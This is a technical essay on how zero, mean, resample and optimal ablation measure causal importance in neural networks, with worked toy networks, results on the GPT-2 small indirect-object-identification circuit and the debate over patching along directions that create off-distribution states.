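# What partial and stochastic ablation can and cannot show about causal importance in neural networks

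## Components, interventions and five small test networks

Ablation is an intervention that removes or weakens the contribution of one part of a neural network while the rest keeps running. Researchers use it to judge causal importance. If the output changes, the part had some influence on it. Complete ablation removes the whole contribution. Partial ablation scales it down, say to 30% of its usual size, and stochastic ablation sets its size at random, usually for many parts at once. These techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out which internal computations produce a network's behaviour.

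Transformers, the networks behind current language models, compute attention weights, which set how strongly each earlier word feeds into the processing of the current one. Before interpretability researchers turned to ablation, early studies treated these weights as explanations. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how that practice lost support. In 2019 Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could yield identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that deleting the most heavily weighted words often changed little. In the same year Michel and colleagues removed the 144 attention heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most removals barely affected performance.

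A small drop like this may mean that the head does nothing useful, that another head can do the same job, or that later parts of the network made up for the loss. Measures of importance respond differently to these situations, which is one reason they often give different rankings of the parts of a single network.

### Networks as graphs of components

A graph can represent everything a neural network computes, with a node for each quantity and an arrow from each quantity to those that depend on it. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as a neuron, an attention head, a direction in the space of internal activity, or a piece of a weight matrix. A circuit is a set of components and connections in the graph that is responsible for some behaviour.

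In a transformer most of the arrows pass through one shared channel. The network cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Every layer reads the current sum and adds its own output. With x for the stream at one token position, an attention layer with twelve heads followed by an MLP layer (a multilayer perceptron) performs two additions:

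x′ = x + h₁ + h₂ + … + h₁₂

x″ = x′ + m

Attention heads move information between token positions. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, combines information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Heads in the same layer work in parallel and their outputs are summed, so a researcher can remove one head without changing the outputs of the others in that layer. An MLP layer works within a single position. Each of its neurons computes one number from the stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, the network rescales the stream and converts it into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

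*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) points out that the residual stream carries information around each component as well as through it. Because of this additive design, removing a head never disconnects later layers from earlier ones. The later layers still receive everything the other components have written, and their own outputs can change because the head's output is missing.

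### Interventions, total effects and direct effects

To intervene on a network, a researcher overwrites one value during a run and lets the rest of the computation proceed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, formalise this by treating the network's graph as a causal model. The input u sets the outside conditions, and every other value follows from it. The notation do(Z = z′) stands for fixing component Z at the value z′. This cuts the arrows that lead into Z, so that nothing upstream affects it any longer, while everything downstream of Z recomputes. If Y(u) is the output of the intact network, then

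total effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u).

The direct effect requires a second intervention. The researcher changes Z but holds all the other components, M, at the values m(u) that they had in the intact run:

direct effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u).

The total effect of intervening on a component is the change in output when everything after the component can change in response, and the direct effect is the part of that change that reaches the output without passing through later components.

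Both notions are older than their use on neural networks. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates them with a contraceptive pill that may cause thrombosis. Pregnancy also raises the risk of thrombosis, and the pill prevents pregnancies, so its total effect mixes a harm with a benefit. The direct effect is that of the pill's own biological action, with everything else held fixed. One still has to choose the level at which to hold everything else. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only during treatment, and whom the treatment helps only in combination with aspirin. The treatment has no direct effect if aspirin is held at the untreated level, which is none, but it has one if aspirin is held at some positive level. Pearl calls the first quantity the natural direct effect and the second the controlled direct effect.

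McGrath and colleagues use the natural definition. The effect it defines is difficult to measure in medicine, because the same patient would have to be both treated and untreated. In a network, however, a researcher can run the same input any number of times and overwrite different values each time.

Papers differ in what they measure as a direct effect. McGrath and colleagues convert a layer's output straight into logits, with the final rescaling factor fixed, so no later layer responds. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) use what they call path patching. They replace one head's output with its output on another input and freeze all the other heads, but let the MLP layers recompute, so their direct effect includes any effect that passes through the MLP layers.

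*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, and as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. The definition of necessity does not specify what else the experimenter holds fixed. A component can have either property without the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, match the two properties to different experiments. Putting a corrupted activation into a normal run tests whether the normal activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour, and putting a normal activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. According to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, an intervention of either kind supports a claim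 about what that particular edit does to a chosen metric on the prompts tested, but does not by itself establish that the component is the mechanism behind the behaviour.

There are four kinds of measures of importance. A researcher can replace a component's output, for instance with zero (zero ablation), its average over many inputs (mean ablation) or its output on a different input (resample ablation). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also lists replacement with the constant that minimizes the model's loss. Scaling multiplies the component's output by a mask, a number from 0 to 1, where 1 leaves the component intact and 0 removes it. Random masking draws masks from a probability distribution, usually for many components at once. A gradient is the rate at which the network's output would change if the component's output changed very slightly, and measuring it doesn't require removing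 anything.

### The indirect object identification circuit

Many ablation experiments test GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI). OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, and it has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In IOI, the model should continue a text such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects.

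"Interpretability in the Wild" measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and GPT-2 small gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one.

Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 heads, which they sorted into seven groups. In the usual notation, 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

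| Group | Heads | Role on the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about "John" to the token after its first occurrence |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Mark at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Supply the same information by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
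| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 (these four resemble the name movers); 9.7, 10.2, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute more once the name movers are gone |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, here John. Wang and colleagues ran the original sentences but overwrote the outputs of these four heads with their outputs on altered sentences. This reversed the information about which name was repeated, where it stood, or both. Reversing only the identity cut the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing only the position brought it to −0.99, and reversing both brought it to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The position of the repeated name evidently matters more here than its identity.

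Wang and colleagues also tested whether the name movers copy names. They simulated a head attending fully to a name and checked whether that name was among the five highest logits. It was more than 95% of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The account still has gaps, since the study left all the MLP layers in place, and the circuit's heads retained 87% of the logit difference when every other head was set to its average.

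Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, repeated several of these experiments. When they measured one head at a time with the other heads frozen, the three name movers lowered the logit difference most and the two negative name movers raised it most, as in the original study. The role of the S-inhibition heads held up for 9.9 and 10.0 but not for 9.6. When they then set all three name movers to their averages at once and let the rest of the model respond, the logit difference went from 3.484 to 3.520. The heads with the largest direct effects in the model thus had almost no joint total effect. Wang and colleagues had found a similarly small effect, a drop of only 5%, and discovered the backup name movers by searching for what had taken over.

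Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the IOI circuit the closest approximation to ground truth in a realistic language model, because its discoverers removed whole groups of heads as well as single ones. But the circuit describes only one trained model, GPT-2 small. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer, meaning that inserting those heads' activations from another sentence usually switches the output to that sentence's answer. The set had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of five models with the same architecture that shared a training recipe but had different random seeds. All six models solved the task almost perfectly.

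### Five test networks

Nobody knows the true role of a head in a language model independently of the experiments, so it is hard to tell whether a measure is wrong. To avoid that problem, this section uses five networks invented for illustration and small enough to compute by hand. Each has an output y and a component a, and some have a second component b. In the normal run, a = b = 1.

1. **Sole route**, y = a. The whole output comes from a.
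2. **Redundant pair**, y = min(1, a + b). Either component can supply the full output, and having both adds nothing.
3. **Joint requirement**, y = ab. The output needs a and b together.
4. **Cancelling pair**, y = 1 + a − b. Here a raises the output and b lowers it by the same amount, on top of a constant 1 that depends on neither.
5. **Counterweight**, y = a + r, with r = −0.5a. The component a drives the output, and a later component r reads a and takes half of its contribution back.

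Removal here means setting a component to zero. The last two columns give the fall in y.

| Network | Intact y | y without a | Fall without a | Fall without a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sole route | 1 | 0 | 1 | no b |
| 2. Redundant pair | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3. Joint requirement | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Cancelling pair | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Counterweight | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | no b |

Removing a alone lowers y by 1 in the sole route, the joint requirement and the cancelling pair, although a plays a different role in each. In the redundant pair, removing a alone leaves y unchanged, even though a could produce the entire output by itself. Removing both components exposes this redundancy, because it eliminates the output even though neither removal has an effect on its own. Joint removal is misleading in the cancelling pair. There, y stays at 1 when both components are removed, so neither seems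 to matter, but removing a alone lowers y to 0 and removing b alone raises it to 2.

The redundant pair corresponds to an OR circuit and the joint requirement to an AND circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda use these two circuits to explain why experiments disagree. Corrupting one input at a time detects both inputs of an AND circuit and neither input of an OR circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that a later head that depends on an earlier one behaves like an AND, and that backup heads behave like an OR.

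The counterweight network is named after a term from *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026). A counterweight is a component that opposes another in the intact network and opposes it less when the other weakens. On the IOI task, seven of the ten heads that the paper's intervention could reach fitted this description. McGrath and colleagues had earlier described an extreme form, with r = −a, in which the later component erases a's whole contribution, so removing a changes nothing. Unlike b in the cancelling pair, which keeps its value when a is removed, r shrinks along with a.

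That response also makes the direct effect of removing a differ from its total effect. In the first four networks, no component lies between a and the output, so the two effects are equal. In the counterweight network, removing a while holding r at −0.5 changes y from 0.5 to −0.5, so the direct effect has size 1. If r is free to respond, it goes to 0 and y changes from 0.5 to 0, so the total effect has size 0.5.

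## What to put in place of a removed component

In the test networks, removing a component meant setting it to zero. In a language model this choice needs a justification, because later layers compute with whatever value replaces the component. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Researchers have tried several other replacements, and a component's measured importance can change severalfold depending on which one is used.

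### Four replacement values

Let A(x) be the output of component A on input x, and let M_A(x, v) be the output of the whole network on x when A(x) is replaced by v. Let X and X′ be independent draws from a distribution of inputs, such as the IOI sentences, and let E be the average over such draws.

| Method | Value that replaces A(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | E[A(X′)], the component's average output |
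| Resample ablation | A(X′), the component's output on an independently drawn input |
| Optimal ablation | a*, the constant v that minimises E[L(M_A(X, v), M(X))] |

Here L is a loss, a number that grows as the ablated network's output moves away from M(X), the intact network's output. Li and Janson (2024) introduced optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, using as their loss the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. To find a*, they start from the mean and repeatedly adjust it in the direction that lowers the loss.

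Their measure of importance is the ablation loss gap:

Δ = E[L(M_A(X, v), M(X))] − E[L(M(X), M(X))].

The last term is zero because the intact network does not differ from itself. The gap compares the ablated network's predictions with the intact network's, not with the correct answers, so every change in the output counts, even one that improves accuracy.

Li and Janson also require that the replacement in "total ablation" be statistically independent of the input, so that it carries no information about the input. All four methods meet this condition. Adding random noise to A(x) does not, because the sum still depends on x. Counterfactual ablation, a variant of resampling that uses a matched version of the current input, doesn't meet it either. For example, a sentence in which Alice gives Bob a bone becomes the same sentence about Charlie and David, so the replacement still reflects all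 the wording that the two sentences share.

No total ablation can have a smaller loss gap than optimal ablation. Let g(v) be the average loss when the component outputs the constant v on every input. If a method draws v at random, independently of the input, its loss is the average of g over its draws, which cannot be smaller than the minimum, g(a*). The same bound applies to zero and mean ablation because each uses a single constant. The mean is the best constant if the network's output is a linear function of the component and the loss is the squared error, but language models are usually far from linear.

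### Lost information and misleading values

A replacement can do damage in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers needed. Spoofing inserts wrong information, which may make the network respond as it would to a different input, or may conflict with what the other components supply and produce activity that never occurred in training. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) likewise divides the harm from ablating a neuron into lost information and added noise.

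Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Given the first input, the classifier assigns the first label a probability of 1. If it had only lost the component's information, it should assign each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead replaces the component's output with its output on the second input, the classifier assigns the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

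Zero, mean and resample ablation all remove the component's information about the input, as does replacing it with a*. Any increase in loss from the first three beyond the optimal gap must therefore come from spoofing. Li and Janson measured this excess on the IOI task by ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers separately.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
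|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation gave about nine times the gap of optimal ablation, resample ablation nearly six times and mean ablation three times. Most of the harm that these methods measure in GPT-2 small therefore comes from the inserted value. The methods also rank components differently, and zero ablation's ranking agrees least with counterfactual ablation's. Li and Janson treat the high agreement between counterfactual ablation and their own method, optimal ablation, as evidence for the latter, because matched inputs avoid much of the conflicting information. This is reasonable support, though counterfactual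 ablation's ranking is not known to be correct either.

The methods also differ when a researcher ablates most of the network at once. Li and Janson divided GPT-2 small into 32,491 connections and searched for circuits that keep the IOI behaviour when everything else is ablated. At 1,000 connections, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best one under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. The circuit that researchers had found by hand also compared better with the search results under optimal ablation. The best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower, whereas under the other methods even smaller circuits had losses 84–85% lower than the manual one.

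Li and Janson tested whether the fitted constants do some of the task themselves by fitting constants for random circuits of 400 to 500 connections, though with less training than in their main experiments. These circuits had an average loss of 2.723 on IOI, against 0.176 for an optimised circuit, so the constants could not produce the behaviour from arbitrary parts of the network. Li and Janson acknowledge that a fitted constant may bring out a mechanism that the intact network does not use for the task, and that a component that always conveys precise information may have no neutral value. A small optimal gap therefore shows that the rest of the network can perform nearly as well without the component's information if it receives a suitable constant, but the intact network may still use that information.

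### The case for resampling

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a network by resampling whatever is irrelevant according to the explanation. *Causal scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the method, gives three arguments in an appendix for resampling a component instead of setting it to zero or to its mean.

Zero and the mean may both be far from anything the component outputs on real inputs. For instance, if a component outputs only −1 and 1, equally often, its mean is 0, which it never outputs. A resampled value is always one that the component produces on some input, but its combination with the values of other components may not occur on any real input.

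Replacing a module's output with a constant can also shift performance in an arbitrary direction. Chan and colleagues imagine a network that predicts a number and gives larger answers when a certain module is set to its mean, even though the module is irrelevant to the inputs under study. Mean ablation worsens the network's predictions if they are usually too high, which makes the module look useful, and improves them if they are usually too low, which makes it look harmful. Resampling avoids both errors because it gives the module only values that it takes anyway.

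The remaining argument against constants is that they remove variation the network may depend on. Suppose a network has three modules, M1, M2 and M3, and was trained with dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random so that it learns to work without them. The network normally uses M1 and M2, but if M2 is off, M3 takes over and performance barely falls. Zero ablation of M2 causes M3 to take over, so M2 appears to do almost nothing. Resampling M2 gives the network a wrong signal without causing M3 to take over, and performance drops.

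This last example supports resampling only for some claims. Resampling correctly shows that the network uses M2. But the network performs almost as well without M2, so zero ablation gives the right answer when the question is whether the behaviour would fail without it.

A more general objection is that resampling pushes the network towards the answer that suits some other input. In the classifier with two inputs, it can turn a loss of information into a confident error, which exaggerates the information's importance. Pochinkov and colleagues found a large difference between resampling and other methods in Mistral 7B. The intact model predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time. With a random half of its attention neurons replaced, accuracy was 49.7% under mean ablation and 48.0% under zero ablation, but only 17.9% to 27.0% under resampling. Their replacement activations came from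 random characters, random tokens or generated text, which made this a harsher test than the one Chan and colleagues propose, which draws from the dataset under study. However, when Pochinkov and colleagues replaced 90% of the attention neurons in RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, resampling from random tokens gave the lowest loss.

One can also defend mean ablation as a way to approximate many resamples with less compute. Averaging the network's output over all possible resamples gives E[M_A(x, A(X′))]. Mean ablation averages the component first and then runs the network once, which gives M_A(x, E[A(X′)]). The two are equal if the output is linear in the component, but can differ otherwise. In the redundant pair, y = min(1, a + b), suppose b is fixed at 0.5 and a is 0 or 1 equally often. Mean ablation sets a to 0.5, so y = 1. Resampling makes y equal to 0.5 half the time and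 1 the other half, for an average of 0.75.

### The test networks with a varying signal

So far, a and b in the test networks have been 1 in the normal run, but we need a signal that varies to compare the four replacements. We can use the sole route, y = a, with inputs where a is 0 or 1 equally often. When a = 1, zero ablation lowers y by 1. Mean ablation sets a to 0.5 and lowers y by 0.5. Resampling leaves y at 1 in half the draws and lowers it to 0 in the other half, so y also falls by 0.5 on average.

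On an input with a = 0, mean and resample ablation raise y by 0.5 on average. Averaging the changes over all inputs cancels these increases against the decreases, so the component appears to have no effect. Squaring each change before averaging prevents this. The next table gives the average squared change in y when a is replaced, assuming that a and b always carry the same signal, which is 0 or 1 equally often. The optimal constant here minimises this average, and r in the counterweight network is not held fixed.

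| Network | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole route | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Redundant pair | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Joint requirement | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Cancelling pair | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Counterweight | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

Resampling produces twice the squared change of mean ablation in every row, because it removes the component's original variation and also adds the variation of the random draw. The two methods still make the same average change to y in the sole route.

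When both components of the redundant pair are 1, neither resampling a nor removing it changes the output, because b still supplies all of it. The 0.25 in the table comes entirely from inputs where both components are 0, since half of the draws then set a to 1 and raise y from 0 to 1. This effect is pure spoofing, because resampling removes nothing the network needed to compute y.

Zero and optimal ablation differ most in the joint requirement, y = ab. Setting a to 0 makes the output 0 even when it should be 1. Optimal ablation sets a to 1, the best constant, so the output equals b, which is correct on every input. The output therefore depends on a being nonzero, but a carries no information that b lacks.

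The difference is starker if a is 1 on every input. In the sole route, the mean of a, any resampled value and the best constant are then all 1. Mean, resample and optimal ablation therefore leave y unchanged, even though a produces the whole output and setting a to zero removes that output. These three methods measure how much the output depends on a component's variation across inputs, so they can't detect a contribution that is the same on every input, however large it is.

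*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes a case of this in a small transformer. A program called Tracr compiled the model from known code, without training, so its true circuit is known. At each position in a text, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. For this calculation, one attention head needs each token's position, which it reads directly from the input. The positions are the same for every text, so resampling the connection from the input to the head changes nothing, and the connection appears to lie outside the circuit. Zero ablation erases the positions, so by that test the connection is necessary.

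The disagreement affected an earlier comparison of three algorithms that search for circuits automatically. Conmy and colleagues defined the correct circuit by zero ablation, but the algorithms used resampling or an approximation to it, and none recovered the circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by resampling and had all three algorithms ablate individual connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

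### The question each replacement answers

A component's output can be written as μ + δ(x), where μ is its average and δ(x) is the part that changes with the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains that zero and mean ablation disagree because zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). The study therefore treats a large effect from zero ablation as evidence that removing the heads completely harms the model, not as an estimate of what the heads do in normal operation.

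| Replacement | Question it answers | What can distort the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Does the behaviour survive if the component contributes nothing? | Later layers may respond to zero as a misleading signal |
| Mean | Does the behaviour depend on how the component departs from its average? | The average may be a value that the component never produces |
| Resample | Does the behaviour depend on the component matching the current input? | The new value can push the output towards another input's answer |
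| Optimal | How well can the rest of the network do with the best fixed value here? | The fitted value may bring an unused mechanism into play |

For every method except zero ablation, what the ablation tests also depends on the set of inputs. Every IOI sentence calls for a name as the next word, so the part of a component's output that conveys this may be the same across the set. If so, a mean over IOI sentences preserves it, while a mean over ordinary text would not. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that leads the model to output a name, and mean ablation if it should include only the mechanism that chooses between the names.

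The set of inputs also affects how misleading a resampled value is. Li and Janson compared IOI with the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small reads the year an event began and completes the sentence with a later year. The greater-than sentences all share a template, so a value from another sentence mostly fits the words around it. IOI has many templates, so the same position may hold unrelated words in different sentences. The optimised circuits for greater-than had a loss of 0.056 under resampling and 0.033 under mean ablation. For IOI, the losses were 1.779 and 0.264.

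### How much the choice changes results

Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 how strongly published results on circuits depended on such choices. Their main case was the IOI circuit and its score of 87%. This percentage is a measure of faithfulness, or how well a behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit:

faithfulness = 100 × (logit difference with the rest ablated) / (logit difference of the intact model).

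Wang and colleagues had averaged over sentences containing three different names, and had left the circuit's heads intact only at the token positions where the circuit uses them. Resampling from such sentences instead of averaging over them lowered the score. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised it, and the median went well above 100% when Miller and colleagues also kept to the circuit's token positions. Ablating at every token instead lowered the score again. Averaging over more sentences gave higher scores.

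These differences were large, and scores for single sentences also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average described many of them badly. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. A faithfulness score means little unless the study states which value replaced the ablated parts, and over which inputs.

In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) cut GPT-2 small down to the parts needed to complete three-letter acronyms. Zero ablation of a head is equivalent to deleting it, while mean ablation is equivalent to replacing its output with a fixed vector. Deletion could shrink the model by at most about 20% before accuracy collapsed. With fixed vectors, a model 33% smaller got every validation example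 right with only two working heads, as long as it kept all its MLP layers. The other 142 heads did not need to respond to the input, but this does not show they were useless, because their average outputs remained in the model.

How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends partly on how far the average activations are from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports an experiment on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For each grammatical phenomenon, the study selected the 1% of units most closely associated with it and ablated them both ways. Across phenomena, the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where the average activations were almost zero. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from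 zero. Much of what researchers know about ablation comes from GPT-2, so the disagreements between methods found there may overstate those in other models.

Mean ablation also weakened the evidence that the selected units were special. Ablating them this way lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, compared with 5.82% for randomly chosen units.

Other recent results are similar under either method. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five selected heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means. The difference is within the variation between samples of the data. Zero ablation of five random heads lowered performance by only 6.0%. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small ranked highest for recalling facts whether the replacement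 was zero, a mean or the activation from another prompt, although the size of the effect depended on the replacement.

No choice of replacement value makes ablating one component at a time reliable when components are redundant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether ablating single heads could identify the backup heads in the IOI circuit. The score was the probability that a backup head ranks above a non-backup head, so guessing would give 0.5. Single ablation scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values, 0.699 with random values of matching mean and spread, and 0.753 with means. The paper's alternative, ranking heads by their effect in combination with other ablations, scored 0.941 to 0.974 with the same four replacements.

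## Interventions that create states the network never reaches

Later layers take input from many components at once, so even a sensible replacement value for one component can be inconsistent with the values of the others. This mismatch can put the network in an off-distribution state, a pattern of internal activity that no natural input produces. If the output then changes, the cause may be the unusual state rather than the loss of the component.

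### Unnatural values and unnatural combinations

A state is off-distribution if one component has a value it never takes on natural inputs. This is a marginal departure. A state is also off-distribution if it is a joint departure, in which every component has a value it often takes but the combination never occurs on natural inputs.

McGrath and colleagues thought resampling was probably the most principled replacement. But resampling a single component keeps only that component's own activation within its usual distribution. The rest of the network is still processing the original input, so the combined state can still be one the network never reaches.

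To illustrate, suppose a and b are equal on every natural input, with both 0 or both 1 equally often, and the network computes

y = b + 3|a − b|.

On natural inputs the last term is always 0, so y = b, and deleting the term would change nothing. If we resample a, it differs from b half the time, and the term then adds 3 to the output.

| Intervention | Average squared change in y |
|---|---|
| Set a to zero | 4.5 |
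| Set a to its mean, 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Resample a | 4.5 |
| Resample a and b from separate inputs | 5 |
| Resample a and b from the same input | 0.5 |

Resampling a in the sole route, where a supplies the whole output, gave a squared change of 0.5. By this measure, a looks nine times as important here as in the sole route, although here it adds nothing to the output on any natural input. Optimal ablation doesn't solve the problem either, because the best constant for a is its mean.

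The problem is general. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved that copying some coordinates of one natural state into another always gives a natural state only if the set of natural states contains every possible combination of the values its coordinates take. If copying never leaves the set, one can build any combination by copying one coordinate at a time, so every combination must be in the set. In our example the natural states are (0, 0) and (1, 1), but copying also produces (0, 1) and (1, 0). If the natural states fill a disc of radius r, combining a coordinate from each of two points on its edge can give a point 1.41r from the centre.

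Resampling related components together avoids some of these clashes. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares copying the outputs of all the selected attention heads from one donor input with using a separate donor for each head, which destroys the dependence between heads. A single donor keeps the selected heads consistent with each other, but not with the components that aren't replaced. The paper also draws replacements from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the heads' real outputs, but cautions that this does not guarantee a natural state. In our example, such draws would keep a equal to b but give them values like 0.3 or 1.2, which neither ever takes.

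Another option is to restrict when a value may change. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this to sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activity as a sum of many features, most of them zero at any moment. One version of resampling replaces every value, including the zeros. Others leave the zeros alone, and some of these also draw the new value from a similar position in the text. The choice of version strongly affected which GPT-2 features ranked among the top 50.

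### The dispute over dormant pathways

An off-distribution state can also produce exactly the output that a researcher predicted. Researchers often patch one direction of a component's activity instead of the whole component. Let v be a vector of length 1, and let p_A and p_B be the amounts of activity along v on inputs A and B. Patching from A into B changes B's activity h_B to

h_B + (p_A − p_B)v.

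Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching gives the answer that a hypothesis predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the search can succeed by combining two directions that play no part in the natural computation. They call one direction disconnected, because it varies with the input but affects nothing later in the network, and the other dormant, because it could affect the output but stays constant on natural inputs. Patching along their sum takes the difference between the two inputs along the disconnected direction and adds it to the dormant one.

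Their smallest example has three hidden units, h = (x, 0, x), and output y = 2h₂ + h₃, so y = x. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, as predicted. But h₃, the only unit that normally carries x to the output, is still 1, and h₂ is 2, although it is 0 for every input.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They patched between sentences that differed in which name came first, to try to make the model prefer the wrong name. The table gives the fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original value. A fall of more than 100% means that the patch reversed the model's average preference.

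| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect vanished when they removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the output. Patching the whole layer even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, they counted a part of the direction as disconnected if the name movers do not use it to decide where to attend. There, patching worked with the full direction, with the disconnected part removed, and with the whole activation. The search also found an effective direction in the MLP activations after they replaced the layer's weights with random ones.

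These results could also mean that the layer contains two real signals that normally cancel, and that patching along one direction separates them. Grant and colleagues give an example in which y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄ and h₁ always equals h₂. Patching h₂ from the state (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1) changes y from 1 to −1, the correct answer for the source input, even though h₁ and h₂ never affect natural outputs. Makelov and colleagues thought such cancellation unlikely in GPT-2. They argued that almost any MLP layer between two communicating components will contain a direction that appears to carry the message, and that it would be surprising if all of those layers took part.

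Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion" and treated these effects as facts about how networks work. They pointed out that natural activity usually varies in some directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction can also have a disconnected part. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that the direction of h₃ carries the signal. When Wu and colleagues removed its disconnected part, the patch from 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the test appeared to reject the correct direction.

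That counterexample depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the remaining vector shorter than length 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as the definition of patching along a direction requires, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5 under this version of the test, because only one direction in this tiny network affects the output. The example therefore can't show whether the test works.

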